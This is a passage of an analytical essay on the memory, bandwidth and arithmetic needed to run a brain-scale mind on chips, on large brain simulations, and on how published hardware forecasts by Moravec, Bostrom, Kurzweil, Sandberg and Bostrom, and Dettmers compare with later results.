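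For a computer, the second count matters more. An ordinary computer has to fetch each synaptic weight from memory, while a brain already has the weight where the signal arrives. So most of the computer's traffic would consist of weights.

### How many chips?

Suppose a program stores 10^14 synapses at one byte each, performs 10^15 FLOP/s, and reads a synapse's weight only when a spike arrives. If each synapse receives one spike per second on average, the top of Carlsmith's range for firing rates, the program reads each weight about once a second.

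Matching one human brain would take 10 V100s for arithmetic (10^15 ÷ 10^14), 100 for memory bandwidth (10^14 ÷ 10^12), and about 3,300 for memory capacity (10^14 ÷ (3 × 10^10)).

The numbers are different for newer chips, but their order is the same. By Ma and Patterson's figures, one stack of AI-chip memory holds 48 gigabytes and transfers 1,638 gigabytes per second, so a chip with eight stacks would hold 384 gigabytes and transfer about 13,100 gigabytes per second. Jacob Cannell, who writes about brains and AI hardware, says GPUs from about 2022 can do up to 10^15 low-precision operations per second, as quoted in Steven Byrnes's *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). The last column below combines these figures, so it describes a plausible recent chip, not a particular product.

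| Requirement | V100s | Chips with eight memory stacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic: 10^15 FLOP/s | 10 | 1 |
| Memory bandwidth: 10^14 bytes per second | 100 | 8 |
| Memory capacity: 10^14 bytes | 3,300 | 260 |

Capacity is by far the largest requirement, and hardware with enough of it also has more than enough memory bandwidth. A V100 can read its whole memory in 0.03 seconds, so the V100s needed to store a model of any size can read all of it about 33 times a second. The newer memory allows 34 full reads a second.

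So memory bandwidth becomes the tighter limit only if the program uses each weight more than about 33 times a second. A program that updated every synapse every millisecond would use each weight 1,000 times a second and need 10^17 bytes per second, the bandwidth of 100,000 V100s. Scattered reads could also use up the spare bandwidth, because memory delivers data in blocks. A program that used only one byte of each 32-byte block would lose nearly all of the spare bandwidth. Programmers can avoid much of this waste by storing together the weights that one neuron's spikes will need.

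Spreading the model over thousands of chips creates a third kind of traffic, between the chips. Suppose 86 billion neurons each fire once a second and have about 1,160 synapses each, scattered at random over 3,300 V100s. Each neuron's synapses would sit on nearly 1,000 different chips, so every chip would receive about 25 billion messages a second. Each message needs five bytes to identify the neuron that fired, so the messages would use about 40% of each chip's bandwidth to other chips.

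That fits in theory, but it leaves little room for the overhead of sending billions of tiny messages. If the program runs in one-millisecond steps, the chips also have to finish each exchange within a millisecond to keep up with real time. Placing neurons that are heavily connected to each other on the same chip would greatly reduce the traffic between chips if most connections are local. Christiano estimates that only about 1% of the brain's traffic travels far.

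One byte per synapse is also optimistic. Eugene Izhikevich, a neuroscientist who built a very large brain simulation, said he needed 10,000 terabytes to store its synaptic weights, a hundred times the capacity in this example. He didn't have that much memory, so his program regenerated the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step, according to Carlsmith. This replaces storage with arithmetic and works when a rule generates the connections, but it presumably wouldn't work for a brain whose connections depend on a lifetime of experience.

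### One mind or a thousand?

These requirements are most burdensome for someone who wants to run a single mind. At $10,000 per V100, enough V100s to supply one mind's arithmetic would cost about $100,000, enough for its memory bandwidth about $1 million, and enough for its memory capacity about $33 million. AI Impacts' threshold for hardware that costs no more than a human worker was about $2.6 million. By that standard, the arithmetic and bandwidth for one mind are affordable, but the memory capacity is about 13 times too expensive.

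The 3,300 V100s that store the weights can do enough arithmetic for about 330 minds, so running one mind would leave 99.7% of that capacity idle. If 330 copies of a mind shared the same stored weights, each could run at 10^15 FLOP/s on about $100,000 of hardware.

Batching saves bandwidth in a similar way, but how much depends on the program. If the program reads all its weights at every step, as a dense language model does, a thousand copies that take their steps together each need a thousandth of the bandwidth that one copy would need alone. This is why AI companies gain so much from serving many users with one model, as *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI* argues.

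Batching helps much less if the program already skips silent synapses by reading weights only when spikes arrive. With one spike per second and steps of a millisecond, a given neuron fires in one step out of a thousand. In about 63% of steps, that neuron fires in at least one of a thousand independent copies. The chips would have to read its outgoing weights about 630 times a second, compared with 1,000 times if each copy made its own reads, so batching would cut reads by only about a third. With steps of ten milliseconds, it would cut them by about 90%, because more of the spikes would fall in the same step.

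Batching also requires the copies to keep the same weights. *GPUs vs brains hardware and architecture* (2023), a blog post on why brains and AI systems differ, lists continual learning from one experience at a time as a basic constraint on brains. If copies learned this way, their weights would diverge, and each copy would need to store at least its own changes. Batching suits many copies of a mind that has stopped learning, or that learns only when all the copies update together.

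The same post lists limited memory bandwidth relative to FLOP/s as one of the two main constraints on GPUs. Geometry may be part of the reason. A comment on *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI* points out that a flat chip's capacity for arithmetic grows with its area, while its connections to the outside grow only with its perimeter. Doubling the sides of a square chip quadruples the room for arithmetic units but only doubles the room for connections.

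### Does a mind need 10^14 bytes?

The chip counts above assume that the program stores every synapse. Cannell and Byrnes disagree about whether it would have to.

Cannell thinks memory bandwidth is a serious obstacle. The GPUs he describes perform about 1,000 operations for every byte they fetch, while ordinary processors performed about one for most of their history. He estimates that the brain is also near one, because a synapse both stores a weight and applies it. The 10^15 operations per second on a GPU's specification sheet are for multiplying large matrices, where the chip reuses each number many times, but a program that runs one mind would reuse very little. On this view, the remedy is a new kind of chip that stores its weights beside its arithmetic units.

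Byrnes agrees about the chips but thinks that 10^12 bytes per second is plenty. He puts the information in an adult brain at only about 10 gigabytes, or roughly a thousandth of a bit per synapse. First, he guesses that at least a tenth of the cortex mainly stores information similar to what a 2022 language model stores, such as vocabulary and celebrity gossip. He estimates from the size of such models that this part would compress to about 10^10 bits, which makes about 10^11 bits, or some 10 gigabytes, for the whole cortex. Second, a person who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would also end up with about 10 gigabytes, and he thinks that rate may be too high.

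Byrnes points out that synapses also do the brain's calculations, which could explain why it uses 100 trillion of them to store so little. A computer can store one edge detector and apply it all over an image, but the visual cortex has to learn a separate copy for each small part of the visual field. A single fact used in a thousand different calculations might therefore need a thousand synapses.

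A high-end gaming card, the RTX 4090, could read 10 gigabytes 100 times a second. Byrnes thinks this is very likely fast enough for human-speed thought, particularly since people don't seem to search their whole memory at once. Someone may fail to notice that a painting resembles an old drawing until a friend mentions the drawing, which suggests that most memories stay inactive until something prompts them. He gave a 75% chance that a single gaming computer from January 2023 could run a human-level AI at human speed, once researchers had spent a few years making the program efficient.

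Byrnes paraphrases two objections that Cannell raised after reading a draft. First, storing information compactly takes more computation, so a program that fit the brain into 10 gigabytes would need far more FLOP/s. Second, people are more capable than language models, so it is implausible that they store a hundred times less information.

Byrnes answers the first objection with a comparison. One forward and backward pass through GPT-3, a language model from 2020, takes about 3 × 10^11 FLOP. If the cortex performs 10^14 FLOP/s and a tenth of it handles language and related concepts, a thought that lasts 0.3 seconds takes 3 × 10^12 FLOP. So the compact model seems to use less computation than the brain. But the comparison works only if a pass through GPT-3 accomplishes about as much as 0.3 seconds of thought, and nobody knows whether it does. His answer to the second objection is stronger.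 He thinks people are better than language models mainly at working out how to do unfamiliar things, and this needn't depend on how much information they have stored.

In June 2024 Byrnes conceded two points but kept his headline probabilities. A reader had reminded him of Kim Peek, who supposedly memorized at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Their text alone might take 3 gigabytes, and Peek also memorized phone books, which are harder to compress. Byrnes raised his limit to about 100 gigabytes. He also accepted that he had confused the information a brain has stored with the capacity it needs. A learner may have to keep track of a huge number of possibilities, almost all of them false, in case evidence builds up for one.

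The second correction seems more damaging than the first because it gives a reason why a mind that is still learning would need much more memory than its finished knowledge takes up. The first matters too, because 100 gigabytes would not fit in the 16 gigabytes of memory he had assumed for the gaming computer, though his 100-gigabyte figure is only an upper limit.

Much of the disagreement comes from assuming different kinds of program. For a program that follows the brain synapse by synapse, Cannell is right, and 10^14 bytes is a reasonable minimum. Byrnes is describing a program redesigned for ordinary chips, which might well be a thousand times smaller. Language models store a great deal of knowledge in a few hundred gigabytes, but that doesn't show that everything a brain does would fit. A smaller program would also change whether memory capacity or bandwidth determines the number of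 chips needed. A program that held 100 gigabytes and read all of it 100 times a second would need four V100s for capacity and ten for bandwidth.

### Simulations that people have run

Brain-scale simulations offer a check on these calculations, since their builders had to find room for the synapses and move the spikes.

*Digital Twin Brain* (2023) describes the human-scale run, which simulated 86 billion simple neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses of four types on 14,012 GPUs in 3,503 computers. With neurons averaging 7 spikes per second, each second of brain activity took 65 seconds to simulate. An earlier paper on the same run, *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022), explains that the researchers simulated four seconds and took their timings from the last 0.8 seconds.

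They then adjusted the synapse strengths to make the neurons fire faster. The last column below shows the number of spikes the machine delivered to synapses each second, which is the number of synapses times the firing rate, divided by the running time.

| Average firing rate (spikes per second) | Seconds of running time per simulated second | Spikes delivered per second of running time |
| --- | --- | --- |
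| 7 | 65 | 5.1 × 10^12 |
| 15 | 78.8 | 9.1 × 10^12 |
| 30 | 118.8 | 1.2 × 10^13 |

More than quadrupling the firing rate less than doubled the running time, so at 7 spikes per second the machine was nowhere near the most spikes it could deliver. If the trend between the first two rows continues down to zero spikes, a silent network would still have taken about 53 seconds. Most of the time therefore seems to go on things that don't depend on spikes, such as updating the neurons and waiting for other chips. The chips have to wait because all the GPUs move forward together, at the speed of the slowest one.

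This casts some doubt on TEPS as a measure of what a brain simulation needs. Neurons in a real brain fire perhaps once a second or less, and at that rate this program would still run more than 50 times too slowly. That slowness would have little to do with how many links the program could traverse per second. Another program might behave differently.

Arithmetic speed doesn't look like the main problem either. Even if each GPU had only a tenth of a V100's speed, the cluster's peak would be about 1.4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, or about 140 times Carlsmith's best guess for a brain.

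*Digital Twin Brain* names GPU memory as the limit on how many neurons the model could include. Each GPU held about 3.4 billion synapses. At one byte per synapse, a V100 would hold nearly nine times as many, so the program evidently needed several bytes per synapse, ran on chips with less memory, or both.

Other researchers identify communication as the bottleneck. *A Low-latency Communication Design for Brain Simulations* reports that existing methods had not solved the communication bottleneck in simulations of more than 4 billion neurons. *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (2025) identifies sending spikes between the computers in a cluster as the main bottleneck for large networks of simple neurons, whether those computers use GPUs or ordinary processors. The paper also states that no GPU-based simulator had yet scaled to a whole cluster with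 the accuracy neuroscientists need, so it apparently does not count the human-scale run as an exception.

These accounts are compatible, because memory capacity limits how large a model the machine can hold and communication between chips limits how fast the model runs. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* reaches the same view of the field as a whole. For simulations at the scale of mammal brains, Zanichelli and colleagues name memory capacity and interconnect bandwidth, rather than raw processing power, as the main hardware bottlenecks. Insect brain simulations avoid both bottlenecks because a whole insect nervous system fits on a single GPU. The report does not list memory bandwidth within the chip as a main bottleneck. This agrees with the chip counts above, in which the chips that store a synapse-level model have more memory bandwidth than they need.

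The simulation of a mouse's cortex on Fugaku is a reason to doubt that a brain simulation would come close to a machine's HPL score, even with detailed neurons, which might use FLOP/s better because they need more arithmetic for each synapse. The simulation ran at an estimated 7.31 × 10^15 FLOP/s. If it used most of the machine, it achieved less than 2% of Fugaku's HPL score and less than half of its HPCG score. Some of the shortfall could be due to unsuitable code rather than slow data movement.

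The largest of these models is *CerebroSim*, a whole-brain simulator from September 2026 that works at the scale of 100 trillion synapses on LineShine, the top machine on the TOP500. That synapse count is at the bottom of Carlsmith's range for a human brain. *CerebroSim* cites an older paper on the memory challenges of brain-scale simulation and several on reducing communication between processors, so specialists were working on both limits well before a machine could hold a model of this size.

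## What dates follow from computation alone?

Most published forecasts are compute-only, so anyone can check them with the formula from the first section.

### Record machines and home computers

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, gave two dates for when hardware would match the brain. Scaling up from the retina, as he had done in 1988, he estimated the brain's computing power at 100 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second), or 10^14 instructions per second. The largest supercomputers of 1998 did a few million MIPS and cost tens of millions of dollars. He expected their successors to be more than powerful enough by about 2008. But he doubted that anyone would use such a machine to imitate one person, so he cared more about when that much computing power would cost $1,000. He expected this in the 2020s, with home computers matching the brain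 before 2030.

Moravec reported that computer capacity had doubled every two years after the war, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months by the late 1990s. He put the power available to individual AI programs in 1998 at 500 MIPS. Going from 500 to 100 million MIPS takes 17.6 doublings, which would be complete in 2016 at the 12-month pace, 2024 at the 18-month pace and 2033 at the two-year pace. His forecast of the 2020s therefore allowed for some slowing. According to Grace (2015), a post by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, he had seen that slowing by 2009 and moved his estimate to 20 or 30 years from then.

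Grace finds the $1,000 standard puzzling. A $1,000 brain that worked 40 hours a week for a few years would cost about 16 cents an hour, far less than a person earns. She expects someone to build one by the time it costs $1 million, which moves the date a bit over a decade earlier. By her estimate, hardware that met Moravec's threshold became cheaper than a $100-an-hour worker in about 2009 and cost about $3 an hour by 2015. If one accepts her view of what people would pay, that hardware was affordable more than ten years before Moravec's date.

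Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, counted only the fastest machines. He started from a supercomputer that did 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second in December 1997, and used doubling times of 12 and 18 months. For the lower of his two thresholds he took Moravec's 10^14, so the formula gives

log2(10^14 ÷ (1.5 × 10^12)) = log2(67) = 6.1 doublings.

That takes 6.1 years at the faster pace and 9.1 years at the slower one, so the machine should arrive between the start of 2004 and the start of 2007. Bostrom gave a range of 2004 to 2008.

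His upper threshold was 10^17, from a count of signals at synapses, and he dated it to 2015 or 2024. The same calculation gives 2014 or 2022 for 10^17. Rounding seems to explain the difference, because the numbers he multiplied to get the threshold come to 2.5 × 10^17, which gives 2015 or 2024.

Bostrom allowed up to ten more years for such machines to reach AI researchers after weapons laboratories had them. He also thought that Moore's law, the observation that chips improve at a steady exponential rate, was of little use for predicting more than about 15 years ahead. By his own account, the later part of the 2015–2024 range was therefore less well supported.

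### Kurzweil's two dates

*The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*, gives one date for matching a single brain and another for matching all human brains together. People often confuse the two. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 10^16 calculations per second, enough for one brain, around 2023, and 10^26, enough for ten billion brains, around 2049.

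Unlike the other forecasters, Kurzweil assumed that the doubling time itself would keep shrinking. He fitted a curve to computers of the twentieth century:

calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11).

For 2023, 3.4 raised to the power 1.23 is about 4.5. Six times that is 27, and subtracting 11 leaves 16, so the curve gives 10^16. The curve's doubling time falls from about 14 months in 2005 to 11 months in 2023 and 8 months in 2049. Because of that acceleration, 33 more doublings, a factor of ten billion, fit into the 26 years between his two dates.

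The curve starts at about 5 × 10^10 calculations per second for $1,000 in 2005. If that number doubled every two years from then on, $1,000 would buy the computing power of one human brain in 2040 instead of 2023.

Other versions of Kurzweil's dates circulate. In a list that Computerwoche published, $1,000 buys 10^16 calculations per second in 2020. AI Impacts traces a more cautious figure to the main text of his 2005 book, where $1,000 buys 10^17 in the early 2030s, less than a tenth of what his own curve gives for that time. Kurzweil reasoned that at that price, a trillion dollars of yearly spending would buy computing equal to all living human brains. The "all brains" date therefore refers to what the world buys in a year if it is given as the early 2030s, and to what one person can buy for $1,000 if it is given as the 2040s.

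### Dates by level of detail

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) gives a separate forecast for each level of detail at which a program might copy the brain. The dates run from 2008, for a model of populations of neurons on a supercomputer, to 2201, for a model of single molecules on ordinary hardware.

They used two growth rates. For commodity (ordinary) computers, performance per dollar rose tenfold every 6.4 years, doubling about every 23 months. For supercomputers, it rose tenfold every 3.7 years, doubling about every 13 months. The table gives their dates for the three levels that participants in their workshop thought most plausible. The fourth column is a recalculation, explained below.

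| Level and threshold | Commodity, $1 million | Supercomputer, as published | Supercomputer, recalculated for $1 million | Enough memory, $1 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spiking network, 10^18 FLOP/s | 2042 | 2019 | 2026 | 2019 |
| Electrophysiology, 10^22 | 2068 | 2033 | 2041 | 2019 |
| Metabolome, 10^25 | 2087 | 2044 | 2052 | 2029 |

Sandberg and Bostrom say the supercomputer dates are for a $1 million budget, and Grace repeats this, but it appears to be a mistake. The published dates follow from their growth rate only if growth starts from the full 1.026 × 10^15 FLOP/s of Roadrunner, the fastest supercomputer of 2008, which cost about $100 million. At the same price per FLOP/s, $1 million would buy about a hundredth of that computing power, which would make each date about seven years later.

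The dates in the first row may be too early for another reason. If Carlsmith is right that the spiking network's own inputs multiply to 10^19 FLOP/s, the published dates of 2019 and 2042 become 2022 and 2049.

A 2025 simulation of the mouse cortex on Fugaku allows a rough check on the second row. Scaling it up to 86 billion neurons earlier gave 7 × 10^19 FLOP/s, but that figure did not account for how slowly the model ran. GeekWire reports that it took up to 32 seconds to simulate one second, so a real-time human version would need about 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, a fifth of the electrophysiology threshold. The model divides each neuron into hundreds of compartments, whereas Sandberg and Bostrom assumed 10,000, so 10^22 looks about right for this kind of simulation. Using 2 × 10^21 instead would bring the dates forward by only two to four years.

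The thresholds of 10^22 FLOP/s and above have a bigger problem because they may be beyond the reach of current chip technology. Sandberg and Bostrom cite a 2004 study which found that heat would become the main obstacle and projected that machines would level off between 10^18 and 10^21 FLOP/s. Their dates for the more detailed levels therefore assume that some new technology takes over and keeps up the old pace. They list candidates, such as superconducting and optical computing, and argue that computing has changed its basic technology several times without losing speed. That is a fair reading of the history, but it is weak support for a date 60 years away.

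### Two forecasts without a date

In 2009, Ananthanarayanan and colleagues simulated a billion neurons and 10 trillion synapses, more than a cat's cortex has, at close to real time. Berkeley Lab, which took part in the work, said that simulating a human cortex in real time would need more than 10^18 FLOP/s, a thousand times the speed of the fastest supercomputer of the day. Closing that gap takes ten doublings, which would last until 2020 at Sandberg and Bostrom's supercomputer pace and until 2029 at two years per doubling.

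Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, are much more pessimistic about cost. They estimate that the brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s and that current hardware is about five orders of magnitude (100,000 times) less cost-efficient than a brain. They expect hardware to improve by no more than about two orders of magnitude in 15 years. At that rate, the gap would close in about 2060.

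They don't give that date, because they were asking about 2043. They give a 16% chance that AI able to do a person's work will run for under $25 an hour by then, assuming that someone has already invented the necessary algorithms. On their central figures, hardware in 2043 would still be about 200 times too expensive to match a brain at that price. Most of the 16% must therefore come from the possibility that AI needs far less computation than a brain performs. They allow for this by giving an 80% chance that AI needs between one ten-thousandth and 10,000 times as much computation as a brain.

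### Why memory and bandwidth dropped out

Several of these forecasters also considered memory. Moravec estimated that the brain stores 10^14 bytes, one for each synapse, which matches his figure of 10^14 instructions per second. He argued that computers had always had about one byte of memory for each instruction per second because customers kept the two in balance. By this reasoning, a computer fast enough to match the brain would also have enough memory.

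Bostrom relied on the same ratio. He assumed that each synapse stores about one byte and carries 100 signals a second, so a simulation would do at least 100 operations a second for every byte it stored. A computer with one byte of memory for each operation per second would therefore have more memory than it needed. If a more efficient program cut the arithmetic a thousandfold, memory could become the larger requirement, but he expected such a program to save memory as well.

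Neither argument has held up well. Carlsmith puts the firing rate at no more than one spike a second, which lowers Bostrom's hundred operations per byte to about one and makes memory as pressing as speed. Computers also have far less memory for their speed than they used to. By the old rule a V100 would hold 100 terabytes, but it holds 30 gigabytes.

Bandwidth got less attention. Moravec divided a computer's memory by its speed to estimate how long the computer would take to run through its whole memory, and got about one second for a well-balanced machine. This assumes that the processor can fetch data as fast as it can calculate. Bostrom noted that connections between chips had been a bottleneck in hardware for neural networks, and in a postscript he welcomed a new way of stacking chips that allowed more connections, but he didn't change his dates. Kurzweil's 1999 prediction covered a brain's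 storage capacity as well as its computing power, according to *The coming problem of our iPhones being more intelligent than us* (2015), but his dates come from calculations per second alone.

Sandberg and Bostrom came closest to a bandwidth-adjusted forecast. They dated memory capacity separately and found that, in all three plausible cases, enough memory would arrive no later than enough processing power. They also found that memory per dollar was growing tenfold every 4.8 years while access times took 18.9 years to improve by the same factor, and warned that updating everything in memory would take increasingly long. They proposed using more processors, each with its own memory, which is roughly what supercomputer builders do, though it puts more load on the connections between processors. Sandberg and Bostrom's appendix estimates that updating 10^14 synapses every ten milliseconds would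 require 256,000 terabytes per second, but they never worked out when a machine would reach that rate.

### Which dates have passed?

The forecasts for record machines did well. In a postscript from October 2005, Bostrom reported that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14 operations per second, passing the 10^14 threshold within his forecast range and about three years before Moravec's date. Speed had doubled every 12.6 months on average from the 1997 baseline, close to the faster of Bostrom's two rates. Fugaku passed his upper threshold by 2020, also within his range, with 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

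Kurzweil forecast that by 2023, $1,000 would buy 10^16 calculations per second, enough to match one human brain. Letters from Prometheus' *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025), a newsletter article, finds that even in Kurzweil's own data, $1,000 bought about a hundredth of that in 2023. At the V100 GPU's 2020 price, $1,000 bought 10^13 FLOP/s, compared with 10^15 on Kurzweil's curve. The article gives 10^15 to 10^16 as the likely figure for 2045, which would mean Kurzweil's date was at least two decades too early.

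*Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* concludes instead that Kurzweil's trend continued essentially unabated through 2023. Both descriptions may fit the same data, because Kurzweil's curve rises by 21 powers of ten between 1900 and 2023, and a shortfall of two powers of ten is easy to miss on a graph of that size. That shortfall would still delay the forecast date by 13 years, since two powers of ten are 6.6 doublings at two years each.

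The same data support Moravec's forecast for speed. His threshold of 10^14 is a hundredth of 10^16, so $1,000 bought it in about 2023, as he had predicted. This counts operations on AI chips, some at low precision, rather than the instructions of a home computer. He also expected 100 terabytes of memory to come with that speed, and that part of his forecast is far from being met.

Sandberg and Bostrom's first supercomputer date, 2019, was too early for complete supercomputers but nearly right for bare chips. They expected about $100 million to buy 10^18 FLOP/s. Fugaku cost about ten times as much a year later and reached less than half that speed, although its price included development. But at the 2020 prices in Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), $100 million would have bought 10,000 V100s with a combined peak of 10^18 FLOP/s. The commodity forecast, also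 judged by bare chips, was too cautious. A million dollars would have bought 10^16 FLOP/s of V100s in 2020, a level the commodity trend doesn't reach until 2030.

Machines above 10^18 FLOP/s now exist, so hardware has also reached the speed that Ananthanarayanan and colleagues called for. This has not led to a real-time simulation of a human cortex. Even the human-scale run described earlier, which used much simpler neurons, was far slower than real time.

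| Forecast | Threshold (per second) | Baseline (per second) | Doubling time | Machine | Date | Result so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moravec | 10^14 | A few × 10^12, 1998 | 1 year | Record | About 2008 | Met by 2005 |
| Moravec | 10^14 | 5 × 10^8, 1998 | 1 to 2 years | $1,000 | 2020s | Speed met about 2023, memory not |
| Bostrom | 10^14 | 1.5 × 10^12, 1997 | 1 to 1.5 years | Record | 2004–2008 | Met by 2005 |
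| Bostrom | 10^17 | 1.5 × 10^12, 1997 | 1 to 1.5 years | Record | 2015–2024 | Met by 2020 |
| Kurzweil, one brain | 10^16 | 5 × 10^10, 2005 | 14 months, shrinking | $1,000 | 2023 | Missed by a factor of 100 |
| Kurzweil, all brains | 10^26 | 5 × 10^10, 2005 | 14 months, shrinking | $1,000 | 2049 | Not yet due |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | 10^18 to 10^25 | 10^15, 2008 | 1.1 years | Supercomputer, about $100 million | 2019–2044 | 2019 missed, except by bare chips |
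| Sandberg and Bostrom | 10^18 to 10^25 | 2.3 × 10^12, 2007 | 1.9 years | Commodity, $1 million | 2042–2087 | Ahead of schedule in 2020 |
| Ananthanarayanan and colleagues | Over 10^18 | 10^15, 2009 | None given | Record | 2020–2029 (calculated) | Speed met |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | 10^20 to 10^21 | 100,000 times too costly, 2023 | At least 2.3 years | $25 an hour | About 2060 (calculated) | Not yet due |

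### What puts a date in the 2050s?

No forecast that combines a threshold of 10^14 to 10^17 with a record machine comes anywhere near the 2050s. A date that late needs a higher threshold, and usually a limit on cost as well. Several combinations produce one:

- **10^19 FLOP/s for $1,000.** If $1,000 bought 10^14 in 2023 and the amount doubles every two years, it buys 10^19 in 2056. This would put a spiking network the size of a brain, by Carlsmith's corrected count, on a home computer.
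- **10^20 FLOP/s for $1 million.** Sandberg and Bostrom's commodity trend gets there in 2055.
- **10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s for $25 an hour.** Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's gap of 100,000 closes in 2056 if hardware doubles in value every two years, slightly faster than they expect.
- **10^25 FLOP/s at a moderate price.** Grace calculates that the metabolome level would cost $100 an hour in 2055, if prices fall tenfold every four years. The recalculated supercomputer date for a $1 million machine is 2052.

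The last of these is the least believable, because it needs the fastest growth for the longest time and goes far beyond the heat limit that Sandberg and Bostrom cite. The first three depend more on what the machine is for. If 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to do a brain's work, a buyer could already afford that much arithmetic in 2020, and there is no reason to wait for the 2050s unless something other than arithmetic is scarce.

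## How do the dates move when bandwidth is counted?

In the 2015 blog post where he put the brain at 10^21 FLOP/s, Dettmers argued that memory and network bandwidth had become more important to supercomputers than arithmetic speed. He gave 2037, 2053 and 2078 as dates for a machine to match a brain. If his method had counted arithmetic alone, it would have given about 2042.

### Three dates from one score

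The baseline is Tianhe-2, the Chinese machine that led the TOP500 at the time. Dettmers considered its HPL score a poor guide to practical work and used its HPCG score of 0.58 petaflop/s instead. The gap to his threshold is

log2(1.075 × 10^21 ÷ (5.8 × 10^14)) = log2(1.85 million) = 20.8 doublings,

which he rounds to 21. He then counts forward from 2015 at three different rates:

- **2037** is his date for growth at the pace of "Moore's Law".
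- **2053** assumes 1.8 years per doubling, his average for the previous 60 years.
- **2078** assumes 3 years per doubling, his figure for interconnect bandwidth.

The first date is labeled Moore's law, but reaching it takes 21 doublings of performance in 22 years, or one every 1.05 years. Moore's law usually means a doubling every two years, which would give 2057, four years after his middle date. He doesn't explain the faster pace. It is close to the 13-month doubling time that Sandberg and Bostrom used for supercomputers, so he may have had the fastest machines in mind.

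If so, the pace was already out of date. The energy researcher Koomey found in *Our analysis of supercomputer efficiency over time* that supercomputer performance doubled about every year from 2002 to 2009, but only every 2.3 years from 2009 to 2019. The Next Platform's *The Supercomputing Efficiency Curve Bends In The Right Direction* gives the study's figures for the top machine as 0.97 and 2.34 years. Signs of the slowdown were visible in 2015, when TOP500 reported that the combined performance of all 500 systems had grown from 274 to 361 petaflop/s in a year, a doubling time of about two and a half years. At 2.34 years per doubling, the gap closes in 2064.

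### The compute-only date he left out

The forecasts of 2037, 2053 and 2078 all start from HPCG, so none of them is based on computation alone.

A compute-only date has to start from the HPL score. HPCG (2014), the benchmark's official results list, lists Tianhe-2 at 33.86 petaflop/s on HPL and 0.58 on HPCG, a ratio of 58. The HPL score was unchanged in June 2015. Reaching the threshold takes 15 doublings from the HPL score and 21 from the HPCG score. The table shows the dates for each baseline at several growth rates.

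| Years per doubling | From HPL (15 doublings) | From HPCG (21 doublings) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.05 | 2031 | 2037 |
| 1.8 | 2042 | 2053 |
| 2 | 2045 | 2057 |
| 2.34 | 2050 | 2064 |
| 3 | 2060 | 2078 |

Counting bandwidth moves the forecast from 2042, which assumes the ordinary doubling time of 1.8 years, to 2078. Switching to the HPCG baseline adds 11 of those 36 years, and lengthening the doubling time to three years adds the other 25.

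That split depends on which change is made first, and neither order is more correct. If the growth rate changes first, it adds 18 years, moving the date from 2042 to 2060, and the lower baseline then adds another 18. Separately, the lower baseline adds 11 years and the slower growth rate adds 18. The other 7 of the 36 years arise because the six extra doublings take longer at the slower rate.

The baseline penalty also depends on the machine. According to TOP500 (2017), Japan's K computer scored 10.51 petaflop/s on HPL and 0.603 on HPCG, a ratio of 17. Sunway TaihuLight, the new HPL leader, scored 93 on HPL but less than 0.5 on HPCG, a ratio of at least 187. At 1.8 years per doubling, the penalty would be about 7 years for the K computer and 14 for TaihuLight. Software also makes some difference. The K computer's HPCG score rose by 41% between 2014 and 2017 with the same number of processor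 cores, presumably because its programmers improved the code.

The three-year doubling time affects the date more than the baseline does, and it is harder to defend. Dettmers bases it on network hardware. The manufacturer Mellanox had just reached 100 gigabits per second, no supercomputer yet used the new equipment, and he expected a long wait for the next advance. But three years appears to be the doubling time for the bandwidth of a single connection, and a supercomputer can also have more connections than its predecessor. If the number of connections also doubled every three years, total bandwidth would double every year and a half, and 21 doublings would end in about 2046.

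Adding connections only partly solves the problem because, as AI Impacts points out, the number of connections must grow faster than the number of processors for all the processors to reach one another quickly. A large machine's useful bandwidth therefore probably grows faster than the bandwidth of one cable but slower than the total bandwidth of all its cables.

The score and the growth rate also don't match, because HPCG depends heavily on memory bandwidth, while the three-year doubling time is for network bandwidth. Dettmers was aware of this. He thought memory bandwidth was the bottleneck for ordinary supercomputing in 2015 and that the network might soon become the bottleneck instead. He also described the bandwidth of ordinary memory as almost static. He expected one more round of gains from stacking memory chips, but nothing certain after that. If he was right about memory, a doubling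 every three years was optimistic.

### Why he expected an even later date

Dettmers considers dates later than 2078 plausible. In his conclusion he favours dates after 2080, and elsewhere in the post he says that an estimate beyond 2100 might not be far off.

One reason is that he considered 10^21 a lower bound on what the brain does. Another is that he expected brain-like programs to resemble deep learning, which he thought would run much less efficiently than HPCG. When many computers train one neural network together, they have to keep their copies of its weights in agreement, which takes a lot of network traffic. Past a certain point, adding computers slows training. He claimed that some TOP500 machines would run deep learning more slowly than a desktop computer.

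This second reason applies mainly to training. A machine that runs one mind doesn't have to reconcile many copies of it, since each weight can stay on one chip. Even if the mind learns as it runs, the chip that holds a weight can update it. The chips still have to exchange signals, but that is probably a smaller burden.

He also listed physical and economic obstacles. By his figures, Tianhe-2 drew 24 megawatts, which cost about $23 million a year. A chip factory cost $9 billion, and that price was rising by 7–10% a year. He expected quantum tunnelling, in which electrons leak between neighbouring circuits, to become a problem in 2016 or 2017, and transistors to approach the size of a handful of atoms around 2025. These are reasons to expect slower growth, but he didn't calculate by how much.

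For the date to be 2100, the gap would have to be about 180 times wider than he calculated, because 85 years at three years per doubling allow for about 28 doublings. The gap could be that wide if brain-like programs ran 180 times less efficiently than HPCG, for example, or if the brain needed 180 times more computation. If the gap stays the same but each doubling takes four years, the date is 2099.

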